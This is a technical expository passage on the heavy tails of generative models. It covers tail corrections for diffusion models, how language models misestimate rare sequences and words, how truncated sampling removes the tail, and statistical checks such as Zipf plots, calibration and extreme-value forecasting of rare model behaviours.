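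The fitted tail is uncertain even when the Pareto form is right. With 300 exceedances out of 5,000 and α = 1.7, one standard error in the tail index changes the estimated 1-in-100,000 radius by about a third. The synthetic-data evaluation went out to that level, and the benchmark used only one trial per data set.

The proof that the corrected samples have the data's tail index assumes that the model's radius already follows a power law, but a Gaussian diffusion model with a Lipschitz network has a light-tailed radius. Raising that radius to a fixed power leaves all its moments finite, so the correction extends the range over which the tail looks right but doesn't make the tail a power law.

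The correction multiplies every variable in a sample by the same factor, so when it doubles the rain in a flooded city, it also doubles the drizzle everywhere else in that hour. It therefore keeps any errors in the sample's direction, meaning the relative sizes of its variables, and can't create a storm that hits two cities together if the model never generates one.

Gamage and colleagues, whose shortfall correction came up earlier, call their method fine-tuning, although it leaves the model's weights unchanged. They minimize

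F(Q) = D(Q‖P) + λ · (ES_P − ES_Q)²,

where Q is the distribution of the moving samples, P is the data distribution, ES is the expected shortfall of the radius, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is a version of the KL divergence that stays finite for two finite samples. It allows some probability to move a short distance at a fixed cost per unit, so samples that don't coincide with any data point no longer make it infinite.

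The penalty is there because D alone stops pushing before the samples reach the far tail. Differentiating it shows what it does: it pushes every sample beyond the quantile along its own direction at a speed of

2λ(ES_P − ES_Q)/(1 − p),

where p is the level of the expected shortfall, and leaves the rest almost untouched. The push is outward if the model's shortfall is too small and inward if it is too large, so unlike radial repair it can correct a tail in either direction. D can also change the directions of extreme samples, which radial repair can't do.

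The method corrected models including DLPM and t-EDM, using one set of hyperparameters throughout. On the Ohio river gauges, it reduced tail error by a factor of 5.4 and overall error by a factor of 9.5 (geometric means). Across all models, data sets and error measures, it lowered the error in 55 of 56 cases.

At any moment the penalty pushes all samples well beyond the quantile at the same speed. Adding the same amount to every extreme radius changes the mean of the tail but not its tail index. A model whose extremes are too similar in size could therefore have the right expected shortfall and still produce too few of the largest events, unless D corrects this.

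## Rare sequences in language models

The tail of a language consists of the many sequences that are each improbable but together carry much of the probability. It isn't a region of large values, because sentences have no size. Single words show the same pattern. Yang and Pan (2026) found in *GRAFT* that 11.5% of the words in a sample of human-written web text were words that occur less than once per 100,000 words of English.

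Longer sequences are rarer still, and the total probability of unseen sequences can be estimated by counting those seen only once. If N₁ of N observations appear exactly once, N₁/N estimates the probability that the next observation will be new. This works because an observation removed at random is missing from the rest exactly when it appeared once. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, applied this Good–Turing estimate to web text. For runs of three or more words, the estimated probability of a new one was still substantial after 10 million observations.

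Language models are trained by maximum likelihood, which penalizes errors only slightly in a tail that holds 1% of the data. Rare sequences make up far more than 1% of language data, so errors on them raise the loss more. But the loss is a single average, so it doesn't show whether rare sequences have the right probabilities.

### A language with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun and colleagues therefore trained a GPT-2-medium model from scratch on 1.5 million sentences and treated it as the true language, L. They drew 1 million sentences from L, trained new models on them, and scored 500,000 fresh sentences from L. For a new model M, the error on a sentence x is

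error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x).

The new models were GPT-2s of several sizes and an LSTM, an older recurrent design. All of them underestimated the probability of most sentences that weren't in their training data, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. But GPT-2-medium's error on the training sentences fell to almost zero by about the fifth pass through the data, regardless of how rare the sentence was.

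LeBrun and colleagues graph the errors without listing their values, but the perplexities they report allow a rough estimate. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token (a word or piece of a word). It was 25.4 for GPT-2-medium after training on 1 million sentences, 21.6 after 30 million, and 20.9 for the best model in the study, which started from pretrained weights. No model can have a lower expected loss than L, so the loss after 1 million sentences was too high by at least ln(25.4/20.9), or about 0.2 nats per token. Over a 20-token sentence, that is a factor of about 50 in probability. After 30 million sentences, the same bound is a factor of about 2. The true error may be larger, since the error curves flattened before reaching zero.

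Any imperfect model underestimates sentence probabilities on average, because the average error over sentences drawn from L is minus the KL divergence. The average error can be negative even for a group of sentences whose total probability is right. If M gives one of two equally likely sentences 1.5 times its true probability and the other 0.5 times, the total is right, but the average error is −0.14. A negative average error in the tail therefore doesn't show that M gives the tail too little total probability.

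A test on damaged sentences is stronger evidence. LeBrun and colleagues swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens at random, up to 30 times per sentence, and scored the 15 million results under both L and M. M assigned too much probability to heavily damaged sentences and to random strings of tokens, but not to the most common sentences. M's tail therefore held too much malformed text and too little of the rare but well-formed text that L produces, rather than being too light overall.

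The true language L in this study was defined by a GPT-2 model and was probably less structured than English, and most of the new models shared that model's design, which should make the task easier. The errors grew when LeBrun and colleagues made L more predictable by sampling it at a lower temperature.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to be less pessimistic about maximum likelihood. It considers the share of true sequences whose probability the model understates by a factor of N or more. The paper proves that this share can be small even when the KL divergence, the average log ratio of true to model probability, is huge, provided the model family contains the true distribution. Suppose a response has probability 1 in 10,000 and the training set has 1,000 examples. About 90% of such training sets don't contain the response, and a model that copies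 the observed frequency then gives it probability zero. The KL divergence is infinite, but the model fails on only 1 true response in 10,000. Computing this share requires the true probabilities, which are known in LeBrun and colleagues' design but not for human text.

### Evidence from larger models

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared two averages of −log q, where q is the model's probability. One average is over the model's own samples (its entropy), and the other is over human text (its log loss). If the model were exact, the two would be equal. They tested four families of open models released in 2023 and 2024, with up to 72 billion parameters. In all four the entropy was higher, and the gap grew as the generated text got longer. The models thus assigned lower probability, on average, to their own text than to human text, which fits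 the excess of malformed sequences that LeBrun and colleagues found.

Increasing model size narrowed the gap very little for prose. In the newer model families, the gap on encyclopedia articles and stories shrank roughly as size to the power −0.13, so reducing it tenfold would take a model about 50 million times larger. For code the power was about −0.35, and the same reduction would take a model about 700 times larger.

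Cao and colleagues offer an explanation based on the Good–Turing share. They assume that a model goes off course whenever it produces a token that appeared only once in its training data. If a token's frequency falls as 1/rank^b, the probability of producing such a token falls as m^(1/b − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. They measured b near 1 for prose, which gives an exponent close to zero, and 1.5 for code, which gives −1/3. With only three data sets, the match is suggestive at best.

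*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) also reports that a model's probabilities are too evenly spread. In a cloze test, people fill in the next word of a sentence. Pythia, an open model, gave a probability of about 0.25 to words that three in four people chose. However, people's guesses need not match how often each word follows in actual text.

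The training algorithm can also bias the probabilities a model assigns to rare tokens, independently of the likelihood. The gradient lowers a token's score slightly when the token is absent from a batch and raises it a lot when the token appears. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, shows why Adam, a standard optimizer, upsets this balance. Adam divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. That average is largest just after the token appears, so Adam shrinks the upward step the most.

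For a simplified version of Adam and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derived the probability at which training settles. Let q be the token's true frequency, B the number of tokens in a batch, and β₂ the setting that controls how long the running average remembers. With κ = (1 − β₂)/(qB), the settled probability is about

q · κ / (2(exp(κ/2) − 1)).

This is 0.77q at κ = 1 and 0.22q at κ = 5, and lowering the learning rate doesn't change it. Kar also trained a small language model on data from a known distribution. With Adam at β₂ = 0.95, the model gave the rarest tokens about one-fifteenth of their true frequency (geometric mean). With β₂ = 0.999, the bias nearly vanished. In pretraining runs with millions of tokens per batch, κ is above 1 only for extremely rare tokens, so the effect matters more in fine-tuning with small batches. Kar leaves open whether the effect is measurable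 in large models.

### Sampling that removes the tail

Language models often sample from a different distribution than the one an evaluator scores, because users commonly change the probabilities at each step to avoid strange text. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, and discards the rest. Temperature sampling raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a T below 1 makes rare tokens even less likely.

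Suppose there are five possible tokens, with the same probabilities at every step.

| Token | Model | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.543 | 0.609 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.272 | 0.226 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.185 | 0.130 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 0.023 |
| E | 0.03 | 0 | 0.011 |
| 20-token sequences with a D or an E | 81% | 0% | 50% |

Top-p removes tokens D and E, which together have 8% of the probability at each step. A 20-token sequence drawn from the full model contains neither token with probability 0.92^20, or 19%, so the sequences that the truncated sampler can never produce make up 81% of the model's distribution. The truncated sampler can produce 3.5 billion of the 95 trillion possible sequences.

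Truncated sampling doesn't change the reported likelihood, because evaluators usually compute it from the model's full probabilities. If the held-out text follows the "Model" column, the average log-likelihood is −1.25 nats per token. Under the truncated distribution, 81% of held-out sequences would have probability zero, so the average would be minus infinity.

Cao and colleagues scored some of the altered distributions on human text and found that lowering the temperature reduced entropy but raised log loss. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, did the same, and left the largest models with too little entropy instead of too much. They proved that a method exists for correcting the entropy without raising log loss, but it is impractical to run.

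Yang and Pan found that the same GPT-2 model produced rare words at anywhere from zero to 1.27 times the human rate, depending only on the sampling rule.

In some models the loss of rare words is unintended. Yang and Pan studied ELF, a diffusion model that refines a whole sequence of word vectors from noise and chooses words only at the last step. It is trained with squared error, so its best prediction is an average over the candidate words. When a rare word competes with a common one, the average tends to be closest to the common one. The table compares the largest ELF model with human text, with words grouped by how often they occur in general English.

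| Frequency of the word | Human text | ELF | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1 in 100,000 | 87.85% | 91.79% | 1.04 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 8.12% | 5.82% | 0.72 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 2.51% | 0.80% | 0.32 |
| below 1 in 10 million | 0.86% | 0.26% | 0.30 |
| not in the dictionary | 0.66% | 1.35% | 2.05 |

Researchers often score generated text by its perplexity under GPT-2, where lower is better. When Yang and Pan gave a smaller ELF model more refinement steps, this perplexity improved from 44.5 to 19.0, even though repetition of four-word phrases rose 12-fold.

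### Checks that carry over

The frequency table is the text version of the occurrence ratio from tail calibration. Both divide one rate of rare events by another. In 100,000 words of human text, about 860 fall in the rarest band, which would give a standard error of 3.4% if they were independent. But a rare name tends to recur within a document, so the bootstrap should resample whole documents. The ratio doesn't measure whether the rare words make sense where they appear.

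A rank–frequency plot shows the logarithm of each word's frequency against the logarithm of its rank. Human text gives a nearly straight line with slope close to −1, a regularity known as Zipf's law. The slope alone is weak evidence, for several reasons:

- *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that typing letters and spaces at random also produces a Zipf-type law.
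- *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports steeper slopes for model text than for human text, but the single-word curves look very similar. The gap widens for longer runs of words.
- Opposite changes can cancel. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), model text had a flatter slope than human text among common words in eight of nine data sets, and a steeper one among rarer words in all nine.
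- *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) follows LLaMA-2 through ten generations of training on model-written text. The vocabulary halved, from 28,412 words to 14,209, yet the slope became flatter, from −1.07 to −0.82.

A better test therefore compares whole curves from samples of equal length, for single words and for runs of two, three and four words.

Calibration checks also work for language models. One can take every case in which the model gave a possible next token a probability near 1 in 10,000, add up those probabilities, and compare the sum with the number of times those tokens came next. If the sum is 100, the count for a calibrated model should be about 100, with a standard error of about 10. A model that ignores context and always gives each token its overall frequency would also pass, so this check should be used together with log loss.

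Some probabilities are too small to estimate by counting samples, so they need a special estimator. Log loss gives that estimator an infinite penalty if it returns zero for an event that can happen, and squared error barely distinguishes an estimate of one in a million from one in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes proper scores that stay finite when the estimate is zero and can penalize underestimates more than overestimates.

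### Tail index and expected shortfall need a number

Tail index and expected shortfall have no meaning for raw text, because sentences have no natural order of size. Hill's estimator can be applied to word counts, which have a power-law tail with index 1/b if frequency falls as 1/rank^b. But the largest counts belong to common words like "the", so the estimate gives no information about rare words.

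Once each text has a numerical score, the earlier checks apply to that score. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) scored texts from TinyStories-8M, a model that writes simple children's stories, with a readability index that estimates the school age needed to understand a text. In 4.2 million ordinary samples, the tails of the score were nearly empty. They then repeatedly rewrote the ends of stories, accepting changes with a bias towards extreme scores, and reweighted the results to correct for that bias. With a similar number of generated tokens, this method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller, although the estimates furthest into the tails could still change substantially with longer runs.

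Some of the hardest-to-read stories were mostly one syllable repeated dozens of times. The model gave them high probability, although they were far outside the range of its training data.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated a different score, the probability p that a query produces a harmful answer. They assumed that ψ = −log(−log p) has an exponential tail, which is the ξ = 0 case of the generalized Pareto distribution, and fitted that tail to the ten highest values. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the 1-in-100 query has p = 10^−6 and the 1-in-1,000 query has p = 10^−4. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two-thirds of its value. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 4.1, so the 1-in-100,000 query should have p of about 1.7%.

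The tail method forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal fit to all the scores. But the tail method's average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.
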